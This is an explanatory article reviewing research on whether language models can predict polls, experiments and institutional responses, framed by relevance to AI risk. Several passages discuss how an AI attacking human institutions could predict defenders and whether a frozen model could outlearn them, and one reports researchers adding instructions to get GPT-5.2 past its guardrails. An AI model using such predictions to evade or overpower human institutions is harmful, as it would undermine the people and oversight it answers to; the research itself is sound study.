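# Language models as predictors of human and institutional behavior

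## How can a language model predict people, and why does this bear on AI risk?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text according to those probabilities. Much of the text these models learn from is about people: what they said, what they decided, what others expected of them and how it turned out. Social scientists and forecasters have therefore begun to use the models to predict human behavior, from answers to opinion polls to votes in legislatures. How well this works also matters to researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, because an AI system that attacked human institutions would do better the more accurately it could predict how people would respond.

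### From predicting text to predicting people

The first and largest stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of books, news, code and forum posts. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start at random values. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that came next.

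Nobody teaches the model psychology during training, but knowing some psychology helps it predict text. Suppose a letter to a newspaper begins, "I have run a shop on Mill Street for thirty years, and now the council wants to charge my customers for driving here." A model that has learned only grammar will spread its probability over many possible continuations. One that has also learned what shopkeepers worry about and how angry people write will put more probability on a complaint about lost trade. Its predictions will usually be more accurate, and training reinforces whatever improves them.

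*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early statement of this idea. A model has no direct evidence of a writer's state of mind, but it can infer from the text what sort of writer probably produced it, with what beliefs and goals, and use this to predict the rest. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the point to the people in a text. It describes a short story, completed by one of Anthropic's models, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

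The text used to train language models is also biased. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that internet text reflects what people say online, which can differ from what they do.

### What training an assistant does to the predictions

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents but works poorly as a chatbot. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they adjust the weights further until the model answers as a helpful assistant would, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Marks and colleagues describe the result as the Assistant, one of many characters the base model can portray, which developers draw out and refine.

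This can make predictions worse. Suppose that 60% of the residents who write about a road charge oppose it and 40% support it. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually wrote. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives opposing letters a probability of 0.6 and supportive letters 0.4. But if raters slightly prefer the supportive letter, reward is highest when the model writes it nearly every time, and the majority view almost disappears from its output. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the base model, which reduces the effect. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human answers, gives a more formal version of this account.

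The largest test so far, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), supports the worry. It assembled transcripts of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measured how much probability each model gave to each participant's responses. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap was small, but in the Qwen family of models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in an older generation to 0.16 in a recent one. Overconfidence alone does not explain the gap, because it would not change how often a model picks the most common choice, and the post-trained models picked it less often.

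*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a similar pattern in strategy games. Base models predicted people better than post-trained models in 213 of 235 comparisons on multi-round games, where players bluff and retaliate. Post-trained models did better on one-shot games and simple lotteries. The paper's explanation is that post-training pulls predictions toward behavior that people approve of or that theory recommends, which makes them more accurate only where people behave that way.

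Post-training does not always make predictions worse overall. Hu and colleagues found that it improved predictions on questions where people largely agree, by up to 40 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, and worsened them where opinion is widely split. Across all their questions, the larger post-trained models scored higher than their base versions, with one Qwen model rising from 13.3 to 27.6. These results may conflict with those of Binz and colleagues partly because the methods differed. Hu and colleagues let post-trained models state percentages in their answers, whereas Binz and colleagues scored the models' internal probabilities. Post-trained models may well be better at the first task, which is to describe a population, than at the second, which is to imitate one.

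The damage also looks repairable. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports experiments in which ordinary assistant models gave longer and less varied answers than people did. Further training on people's own answers brought both length and variety closer to human levels.

### Three ways of asking

Suppose a city council announces that, starting next spring, drivers will pay $8 to enter the city center on weekdays. An analyst with access to a language model wants to predict what will happen.

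She could simulate the public by writing a thousand short profiles whose ages, incomes, districts and car ownership match the census. She puts one at the start of each prompt ("You are a 52-year-old nurse who drives in from the northern suburbs"), asks whether the person supports the charge, and counts the answers. Researchers call the results simulated respondents, and telling a model to answer as a person or official with stated traits is called persona prompting. The result is a distribution, say 58% against, 30% for and 12% unsure. She could also add a sentence to half the profiles promising the money to bus services. If opposition is 51% in that half and 58% in the other, the promise has a predicted treatment effect of seven points, which is the difference between people who received something and people who did not. A real poll could check the predicted distribution, and a real experiment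 could check the treatment effect.

*Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller 2025) describes work in which Nicole Meister of Stanford and colleagues compared several shortcuts for predicting how a group will answer a question. The probabilities that a model assigned internally to each answer option matched human opinion poorly. The match was closer when they asked the model to write out the answers of 30 people or to state the percentages, and showing it how the same group had answered a related question helped further.

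The analyst could have the model play the mayor instead of the public. The prompt would then include the mayor's career, party, past votes and speeches, as well as the petition with 40,000 signatures and the election in eight months. The model replies in character with a decision, perhaps to postpone the charge and exempt small traders. Running the prompt fifty times would show how often the simulated mayor postpones, but not how closely the simulation resembles the real mayor, who will decide only once.

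Assistant training is a particular problem here because, as Anthis and colleagues warn, it makes characters too agreeable. Binz and colleagues found that giving models facts such as a participant's age, gender, nationality and education barely improved predictions of what that participant did. A mayor's public record is much more detailed, so this result is mainly evidence against using sketchy personas.

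She could instead skip the role-play and ask the model for the probability that the charge will be in force by June 1. The mayor is then one consideration among several, along with a pending lawsuit, the delivery of the cameras and the number of other cities that announced a charge and gave up. In June she can score the model's answer, such as 0.65, usually with the Brier score, which measures how far the probability was from the outcome. Anthis and colleagues recommend a similar change even in survey work, asking the model to predict as an expert would, to avoid the problem of agreeable characters.

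All three results could be right at once. Most residents may object, the mayor may waver, and the charge may still start on time because the council has already paid for the cameras. So success with one method is weak evidence that another will work. A model that reproduces polls to the percentage point may be little help in predicting what a particular regulator will do by Friday.

### Baselines, leakage and the noise ceiling

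A model's accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline, which is the score a simple rule would get on the same cases. Suppose 100 cities announced a road charge and 80 introduced it. A rule that every city does what it announces would be right in 80 cases. A model that was right in 78 would do worse than the rule, so it would not have shown any skill.

Hu and colleagues score predicted shares of opinion against a baseline that splits opinion equally between the answers. Suppose a poll finds 60% against the charge, 30% for and 10% unsure, and a model predicted 50, 35 and 15. Half the sum of the gaps is 10 points for the model and 26.7 for an equal split of 33.3% each. The score is 100 × (1 − 10/26.7), or about 62, where 0 means no better than the equal split and 100 means perfect. The benchmark averages the denominator over a whole dataset. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7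 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Newer models may well do better, but an equal split is a weak baseline, and last year's poll on a similar charge would be much harder to beat.

A model can also score well because it has already seen the answers in its training data or search results, a problem called leakage. Suppose a test uses 100 past decisions, and the outcomes of 30 were in the model's training data. If the model gets those 30 right, along with 42 of the other 70, its reported accuracy is 72%, but its accuracy on the decisions it had to predict is only 60%.

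*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into a forecasting test. A web search restricted to the months before October 2024 still returned a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. In 2021, it was an open question whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a test written in 2025 includes only questions whose answers are already known, the answer to this one must be "no".

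Filtering search results helps prevent leaks. In an audit reported in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), 341 of the 2,272 search results that a forecasting program retrieved contained leaks. A filter removed 320 of them, but also 577 clean results. Telling the model to ignore later events is less effective. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), the model may leave those events out of its written reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them. Testing the model on events that have not happened yet avoids leaks, but requires waiting for the outcomes.

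A perfect score may be impossible because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. The best possible score given this inconsistency is called the noise ceiling, and it is usually estimated by how often people repeat their own answers. If residents who retake a survey after two weeks repeat 80% of their answers, a model that matches 68% of them is 85% as accurate as the residents' own earlier answers (68/80). Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which a team led by Joon Sung Park interviewed 1,052 Americans at length, gave a model the transcripts, and reached 85% on this kind of measure. Using people's agreement with themselves slightly underestimates the ceiling. Someone who gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time will agree with herself on 82% of repeats (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecaster who always predicted her usual answer would be right 90%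 of the time.

### What a frozen model can still learn

After post-training, developers normally fix the model's weights and release it. The model is then frozen, meaning that its weights do not change during use, whatever users type.

A model with frozen weights can still use news that is included in its input. Suppose training ended a year before the council's announcement. Asked about the charge with no further information, the model can draw only on its general knowledge of road charges and city politics. If the analyst pastes in the announcement, the council minutes and last week's poll, the forecast can change a lot even though the weights stay the same. This adjustment to information in the current input is called in-context learning. A frozen model's grounds for its forecast can therefore change between January and May if it has a news feed, but not if it receives no new information.

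The model loses what it picks up this way when a new session starts with an empty input, unless the surrounding software saves it, as much software now does. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* lists five parts of an AI agent that can carry lasting changes while it is in use: the weights, the input, stored memories, the program that runs the model, and its tools. Freezing the weights still leaves the other four able to change. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues likewise count in-context learning and memory features, both already in wide use, among the ways a system's behavior adapts after release.

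Some people doubt that current AI could take over because defenders would adapt to an attack. Security teams, regulators and system operators would close the route the AI used, warn each other and change their procedures. The doubters argue that the attacker would therefore have to learn during the attack, which a frozen model cannot do by changing its weights. Others answer that the model did much of this learning beforehand, because pretraining data already shows how defenders behave, including how they adapt when something goes wrong. In-context learning complicates both positions, since a frozen model could still read about the defenders' latest moves. People also disagree about whether reading is enough when the material is really new. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one side holds that understanding has to be in the weights, and the other that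 a model's notes to itself might be enough.

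## Can models reproduce how a population answers a survey?

Language models can reproduce a population's answers to some survey questions, mostly the ones that pollsters already ask every week. In a test published in June 2026, a simulated sample of 1,000 Americans came within about two percentage points of real surveys on approval of President Trump, but missed by 11 points on a question about the federal budget.

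### How to poll simulated people

Researchers poll simulated people, as in the earlier road-charge example, by prompting a model once for each profile and pooling the answers. This method is called silicon sampling. The profiles are drawn from a census or copied from respondents to a real survey. A typical profile describes a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida who considers himself a moderate and leans Republican. Before comparing the totals with a real poll, researchers give extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample.

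The usual measure of error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the real and simulated shares for each answer option. Suppose 57% of a city's residents oppose a road charge, 33% support it and 10% are unsure, while the simulated residents split 63%, 32% and 5%. The gaps are 6, 1 and 5 points, so the average error is 4 points.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method because people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. Suppose 70% of drivers and 20% of non-drivers oppose the charge. If drivers write 80% of the online comments about it, a model trained on those comments will estimate opposition at 60% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20). But if drivers are half of the residents, the true figure is 45%. Asking the model about drivers and non-drivers separately, in their census proportions, corrects the mix. In symbols, the share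 giving answer V is the sum over all backgrounds B of P(V | B) × P(B). The census supplies P(B), so the model only has to estimate P(V | B) accurately.

Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, the backgrounds of real survey respondents and had it list four words describing Democrats or Republicans. They then hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Argyle and colleagues concluded that in US politics researchers could use simulated samples to explore hypotheses before paying for real ones, but they did not claim that the model could simulate a particular individual.

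The best-known early criticism came from Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* They had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate how warmly it felt toward 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. But the simulated ratings varied less than the real ones, and the statistical links between people's traits and their opinions often came out wrong. Later research has mostly cited the paper for its good news about averages, according to Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*

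### Where simulated polls come close

SimBench, the benchmark introduced in the previous section, provides the broadest evidence. The top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100 overall, but its scores varied widely by region. Hu and colleagues report that it scored 67 on American opinion polls, 48 on a survey of African countries, 45 on a European survey and 20 on a Latin American one. The surveys also ask different questions, so geography may not explain the whole difference.

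Scores rose steadily with model size, which is a reason to expect better results from newer models. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

A series of tests by Verasight produced less favorable results. Its first report, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found average errors from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in simulated respondents failing, but it publishes its prompts and questions and reports the successes too.

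In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) ran a larger test. They invited other researchers to submit questions, put these to 2,000 American adults, and had GPT-5.2 answer as each adult. Over 52 questions with a single answer, the average error was 14.5 points. It was lowest on politics, at 12.1, and highest on health care, at 23.4. The model did well on questions that divide the parties, such as whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable (an error of 2.5 points), and badly on questions about personal experience, such as whether people had received inadequate medical care (30 points). Someone's party, age and income are good predictors of their answers to partisan questions but very poor predictors of their personal experiences. The model did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left them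 out of the average.

In June 2026, Verasight tried to build the strongest version it could. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) took 1,000 profiles from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 political questions. The average error fell to 6.6 points. It was about 2 points for Trump's approval and voting intentions for Congress, close to the difference expected between two real polls of 1,000 people. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the American strikes on Venezuela in January 2026, which took place after the model's training.

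Two points is impressive, but copying the latest published poll on Trump's approval would probably do about as well, and Morris and colleagues accept that such polls are already plentiful. They did not test this method or a purely statistical prediction from the 15,000 interviews, so we cannot tell from their results how much the language model added to the survey data it received.

An unfinished draft by Shor and colleagues does use a baseline. Its abstract counts 18 models, though its tables list about 30. They gave the models profiles of more than 17,000 people who took the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, and asked for each person's view on 30 policy questions. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, got 72% of the answers right. Their figures imply that always guessing the majority opinion would have been right about 57% of the time, so the model made roughly a third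 fewer errors than that rule. Its estimates of opinion in the whole sample were off by 10 points on average, and it got the majority side wrong on five of the 30 questions. Most of the models tested were small or older. The survey dates from before their training, so leakage may have helped them.

Miranda and Balbi (2025), in *Simulating Public Opinion*, compared two fairly small language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that learns from examples of real answers. The language models had no training on the survey, but they predicted individual answers about as well as the random forest and came closer to the overall split of opinion on most topics. They were given unusually detailed profiles, which included people's moral and political attitudes as well as their demographics.

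Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, obtained a similar result in Taiwan. Given a person's answers to one set of questions, language models correctly predicted 52% of their answers to different questions, within 6 points of a random forest. Accuracy ranged from 67% on attitudes toward the parties to 23% on Taiwan's sovereignty. This is a good result for models that had seen no examples from the survey, but a researcher who already has good survey data may gain little by switching to language models.

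### The right average from the wrong people

A simulated sample can match the public's average opinion and still misrepresent how much opinions vary. Suppose ten residents rate the road charge from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent), and their scores are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 9, 10 and 10. Ten simulated residents give 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Both groups average 5. But if everyone who scores the charge 0 or 1 protests, three of the ten real residents will protest, and the simulation will have predicted none.

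Errors of this sort are common in the tests. In Verasight's question-by-question results for its survey of 2,000 adults, 43% said that a college degree was "somewhat important" in today's job market, and the rest were spread over four other answers. Every simulated respondent chose "somewhat important", which was the most common answer in every age, income, party and racial group that Verasight lists. A model that always picks the likeliest answer for each profile can therefore identify every group's most common answer and still overstate that answer's share of the population by 57 percentage points.

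Asking for probabilities, as Hu and colleagues and the June test did, avoids this mistake, but a simulation can still misrepresent how each person's answers fit together. Suppose a survey asks 100 residents about the road charge and about new bus lanes, and half support each. Forty support both, 40 oppose both, and 20 support only one. A simulation with 50 residents who support both and 50 who oppose both would match the result of each question but include nobody with mixed views.

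Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how well a simulated sample covers the range of real respondents. They matched each real respondent with the simulated respondent whose answers to 100 questions were most similar, and measured the distance between the two. They then took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a match, and divided it by the same figure for real people matched with other real people. A score of 1 means the simulated sample covers the public as well as a second real sample would, and higher scores are worse.

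On two American surveys, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, where lower is better. Kumagae and Kaneko also created fake respondents by drawing each answer at random from the real percentages, regardless of the person's other answers. These respondents scored 1.16 and 1.25, covering the public better than all six models on both surveys. A statistical method that also kept track of which pairs of answers go together scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both methods had an advantage over the models because they had access to the real answers. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, narrowed the gap but never beat the second method.

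Three of the models generated respondents who clustered too closely around typical profiles. On one of the surveys, the other three generated some respondents whose combinations of answers were unlike any real person's. Generating more respondents improved the scores only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested at that scale still scored about 1.1.

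Assistant training is part of the explanation, because it pushes models toward a single approved answer. Hu and colleagues estimate that it lowered SimBench scores by 1.7 points by narrowing models' answers, but raised them by 6.5 points in another way, probably by making models better at following instructions. It also makes some people harder to simulate. On a questionnaire that measures how manipulative people are, all five leading models did worse than a guess that splits responses equally among the options. Morris and Leff had to add instructions to get GPT-5.2 past its guardrails against generating the attitudes of minority groups.

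But assistant training cannot be the whole cause, since Ku found that statistical models trained on real answers also lose variety. Any method that reports the most likely answer for each person will reduce variety. Mixing several language models does not seem to restore the variety. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 language models on listing words that begin with a given letter. It reports that many produced a plausible average number of words, but that no model or combination of models matched the range of human performance.

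### Stereotyped groups and unstable prompts

The evidence suggests that studying hard-to-reach groups is one of the weaker uses of simulated respondents, though companies often promote them for it. Verasight asked people how often, in the last six months, it had been easy to get the health care they needed. The table shows the answers of the poorest and richest households.

| Answer | People, under $50,000 | Simulated, under $50,000 | People, over $150,000 | Simulated, over $150,000 |
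|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Usually | 33% | 0% | 34% | 96% |
| Sometimes | 17% | 100% | 10% | 4% |
| Never | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Income makes a modest difference to real people's answers. The model's answers separated the two income groups almost completely, and missed the most common answer in both.

In a draft paper, Shor and colleagues found that models relied heavily on a person's party when predicting their views and used other information much less accurately. For Claude 3 Haiku, the typical error was 12 points among Democrats and 24 among Republicans. They also argue that accuracy falls sharply for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures support this only in part. The older GPT-3.5 was off by 27 points on average for Black Republicans, slightly less than for Republicans as a whole. It identified the majority view among Black Republicans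 on only half of the questions, compared with 80% for all Republicans, but the survey included just 121 Black Republicans.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. In Verasight's June test, where the model gave probabilities, it made Democrats less left-leaning and Republicans less right-leaning than they actually were. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice the error for the whole sample. These errors partly canceled when Morris and colleagues combined the groups, so an accurate national figure is weak evidence that the estimates for each group are accurate.

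Losses were smaller in SimBench, where asking about a specific group instead of the general population lowered the leading models' scores by 1 to 5 points, and by about 10 when the group was defined by how religious its members were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the usual loss is probably smaller. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues, in which simulation worked best for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and much less well for Malays aged 35 to 44.

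Results also depend on details of the prompt that should not matter. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about the same 200 people 100 times, changing only the order of the facts. Simulated support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41% across the runs. This was the question with the widest range, and a typical run differed from the average by 1 to 4 points. But a researcher who runs a prompt only once cannot tell whether the result is typical.

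More information does not reliably help either. When Morris and colleagues added a summary of current news to each prompt, most answers got worse because the simulated people all moved toward the national opinion that the summary implied. But asking the model to reason step by step about each person's background cut the average error from about 8 points to 6.7.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

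Since the errors are systematic, a researcher can measure them on a small number of real people and subtract them. Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated residents oppose the road charge. The researcher then surveys 100 real residents and finds that 57 oppose it, while the model had predicted 68 for the same people. The model overstated opposition by 11 points in this sample, so she lowers the overall figure from 70% to 59%.

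Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a more flexible version of this:

estimate = λ × (average simulated answer) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

The first average covers the large simulated sample, and the second covers the people who gave real answers. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the simulation counts. With λ = 1, the formula gives the 59% above, while λ = 0 ignores the simulation and gives the 57% from the real residents' answers. The method chooses λ from the data and sets it low when the model's guesses track people's answers poorly.

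The study tested four small models on three questions, which covered calories eaten the day before, living standards compared with one's parents', and the Supreme Court. Without correction, four ways of generating answers missed the true average by 35% to 86%. A crude baseline that used the previous day's diet or random answers missed by 24%. Correcting the generated answers with 100 real answers per question reduced the errors to 3% to 5%.

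Most of that improvement came from the real people's answers. The average λ was 0.3 on one question, 0.15 on another and 0.05 on the third, so the corrected estimates stayed close to what the 100 respondents had said. Krsteski and colleagues also calculated that adding the simulation was, on average, about as informative as surveying 1% to 7% more people, depending on how they generated the simulated answers, and 14% more in the best case.

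Better models could considerably increase the gain from adding simulated answers. If the simulated sample is very large and the researcher picks the best λ, surveying 100 people gives the same precision as surveying 100 / (1 − r²) people without simulation, where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.25 makes the 100 people equivalent to about 107, and a correlation of 0.7 would make them equivalent to about 196.

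The correction adjusts the total but leaves the simulated individuals unchanged, so it can make the estimate for a subgroup worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the same shift to everyone in the diet survey, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. They also tested ways to divide 1,000 real answers between training the model and correcting it, and the error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for the correction.

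Correcting a model's estimates doesn't require changing its weights during use. Given fresh answers from real people, simple arithmetic could correct them. Simulating more people can't reveal the error. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000, the average error moved only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Predicting without fresh answers is therefore safest on topics such as presidential approval, where published polls have already provided feedback. Nobody publishes weekly polls of the people who would respond to an attack by an AI, and an attacker would struggle to survey even 100 of them.

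## Can models predict how people will respond to something new?

Polls mostly record opinions that people have already expressed somewhere, often in text that the models learned from. Predicting how people will respond to a message or rule they have never seen is a harder test. In experiments on American adults, GPT-4 was about as good as human forecasters at predicting which messages would affect people most. It was much worse at predicting the size of the effects, and its estimates were typically about double the actual size.

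### Seventy experiments on American adults

The main evidence is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They assembled 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples from the United States, covering 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, meaning they filed their plans before collecting the data. Without preregistration, researchers can publish only the comparisons that came out well, and a model could score well just by guessing what they hoped to find.

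Ashokkumar and colleagues predicted treatment effects by comparing the average responses of people simulated by GPT-4 with and without the treatment. Suppose an experiment tests a leaflet saying that a road charge would reduce childhood asthma. If the simulated Americans' average support for the charge is 46 out of 100 with the leaflet and 40 without it, the predicted treatment effect is 6 points.

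Some mistakes cancel out in that subtraction. Real support might be 34 with the leaflet and 31 without. The simulated levels are then 12 and 9 points too high, but the predicted effect is only 3 points off. So a model that does badly on polls can still do well on experiments. This may explain why two studies found different patterns for Republicans. Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote about the study for The Conversation, notes that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Shor and colleagues had found larger errors for Republicans when they tested a different model on people's existing opinions.

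Overall, the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against the results, and 0 means that there is no linear trend. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper on an earlier version of the archive, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. The archive changed before publication, so 0.85 is a rough guide to the strength of the correlation, not the final figure. Predictions with that correlation, once rescaled, account for about 72% of the variation in the effects (0.85²).

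Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the pooled forecasts of many people, a demanding baseline because individual errors tend to cancel out in an average. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pool. Bickley reports that combining the two worked better than either alone, so the people and the model must have made partly different mistakes.

GPT-4 could have read about some of these experiments during training, so the researchers separately analyzed studies that nobody had published or posted publicly by the time its training data ended. GPT-4 can't have been remembering the results of these studies, but the correlation was still high, at 0.90 in the working paper. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also made highly correlated predictions. A frozen model running on private hardware, where no company can monitor or withdraw it, can therefore make predictions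 of this kind.

Models seem to have gained this skill quite suddenly. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models and 119 human experts to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. One experiment is a small test, but the gap between the models is hard to explain by chance.

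### The right order with the wrong sizes

A high correlation shows that a model ranks effects well, but not that it predicts their sizes accurately. For example, if a council tests three leaflets about the road charge, a model might correctly predict which will add the most to public support but be wrong about how many points each will add.

| Leaflet | Real effect | Predicted effect | Model's error | Error if we predict no effect |
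|---|---|---|---|---|
| New jobs | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleaner air | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Refunds for low earners | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Every prediction is exactly three times the real effect, so the correlation is a perfect 1. But the model's average error is 4.7 points, while predicting no effect for every leaflet would give an average error of only 2.3 points.

Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the true ones. If every prediction were exactly double, each error would be as large as the effect itself, which is the same error the model would make by predicting no effect. So GPT-4's uncorrected effect sizes were probably little better than always predicting no effect, even though its rankings matched those of a crowd of forecasters.

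If the exaggeration is consistent, researchers can easily correct it by halving every prediction. But they have to estimate the right factor from real experiments, and it may differ in other settings. *LLMs in the Lab*, a preprint that tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on a math reasoning task and a social judgment task, found that all three got the direction of the effects right. Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the human data, so a correction that suits one model would make another's predictions worse.

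Effect sizes are also hard to get by asking a model directly. The Living Library's *Automated Social Science Language Models as Scientist and Subjects* describes a system in which language models play the people in various social scenarios, including an auction. When the researchers asked the model to predict the effects in these simulations, it was good at predicting whether each would be positive or negative but unreliable about how large it would be. It also predicted the auction's selling prices badly, though the simulated auction closely matched economic theory. Simulating the scene therefore drew on knowledge in the model that direct questions did not bring out.

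How much the effect sizes matter depends on the decision. A council that has already paid for a leaflet only needs to know which draft will work best, while one deciding whether to print leaflets needs to know whether the best draft will add half a point or five. Ranking messages is also enough for some harmful uses. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging existing ones.

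A second archive contained 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many messages or programs against the same outcome. For example, it might compare ten ways of encouraging people to get vaccinated. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results of these megastudies than with those of the 70 experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

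One likely reason is that in a varied archive, a forecaster can score well by getting the direction of each effect right. Suppose four real effects are +2, +3, −2 and −3. A forecaster who knows only their direction and predicts +1, +1, −1 and −1 achieves a correlation of 0.98. In a megastudy, most of the messages have effects in the same direction, so a forecaster has to predict which of ten reasonable ideas will work slightly better than the others. Sampling error also limits how well anyone can score. If the ten ideas really differ by less than the experiment's margin of error, their order in the results is partly luck, and the experts' similar scores suggest that this was part of the problem.

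### Field experiments and published psychology

Survey experiments measure what people say just after reading something. Field experiments change something in people's lives, such as whether they receive a housing voucher, and measure what they do. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested OpenAI's models on 276 field experiments from papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024.

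Claude 3 Opus, a different company's model, first summarized how each experiment worked and listed its conclusions, which came to 1,261 after manual checks. For each conclusion, it also wrote a reversed version and a version claiming no relationship. The model under test read the summary and picked one of the three statements, for example that housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it, or make no difference. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it first considered what would decide the outcome, and 75% when it answered directly. With the same preliminary step, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68%.

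Random guessing would score 33%, but that baseline is too low. Journals favor positive findings, so a reader who ignored the "no relationship" option and tossed a coin between the other two would probably be right almost half the time. A reader who assumed that every program did what its designers intended might do considerably better. Chen and colleagues compared the models with each other and not with simple rules like these. Much of the 78% could therefore reflect which kinds of results economists publish.

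Their check for leakage is also weaker than the one in the *Nature* study. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and accuracy was higher for papers from 2024 than for those from any earlier year. But economists usually circulate working papers long before journal publication, so the training data may have included earlier versions of some 2024 papers.

Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Someone who took a consistent answer as a sign of reliability would be misled on that 18%.

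It would help to know in advance which cases those are. The paper's abstract attributes them to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but the evidence for this is thin. In the best-performing setup, the topic and tone of a conclusion together explained under 2% of the variation in accuracy, about what you'd expect by chance with that many variables.

The test also left out effect sizes. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income".

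Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 154 published psychology experiments and analyzed its answers much as the original researchers had analyzed people's. They counted a finding as replicated if it had the same direction and was again statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. By this standard, GPT-4 replicated 76% of the 618 main effects.

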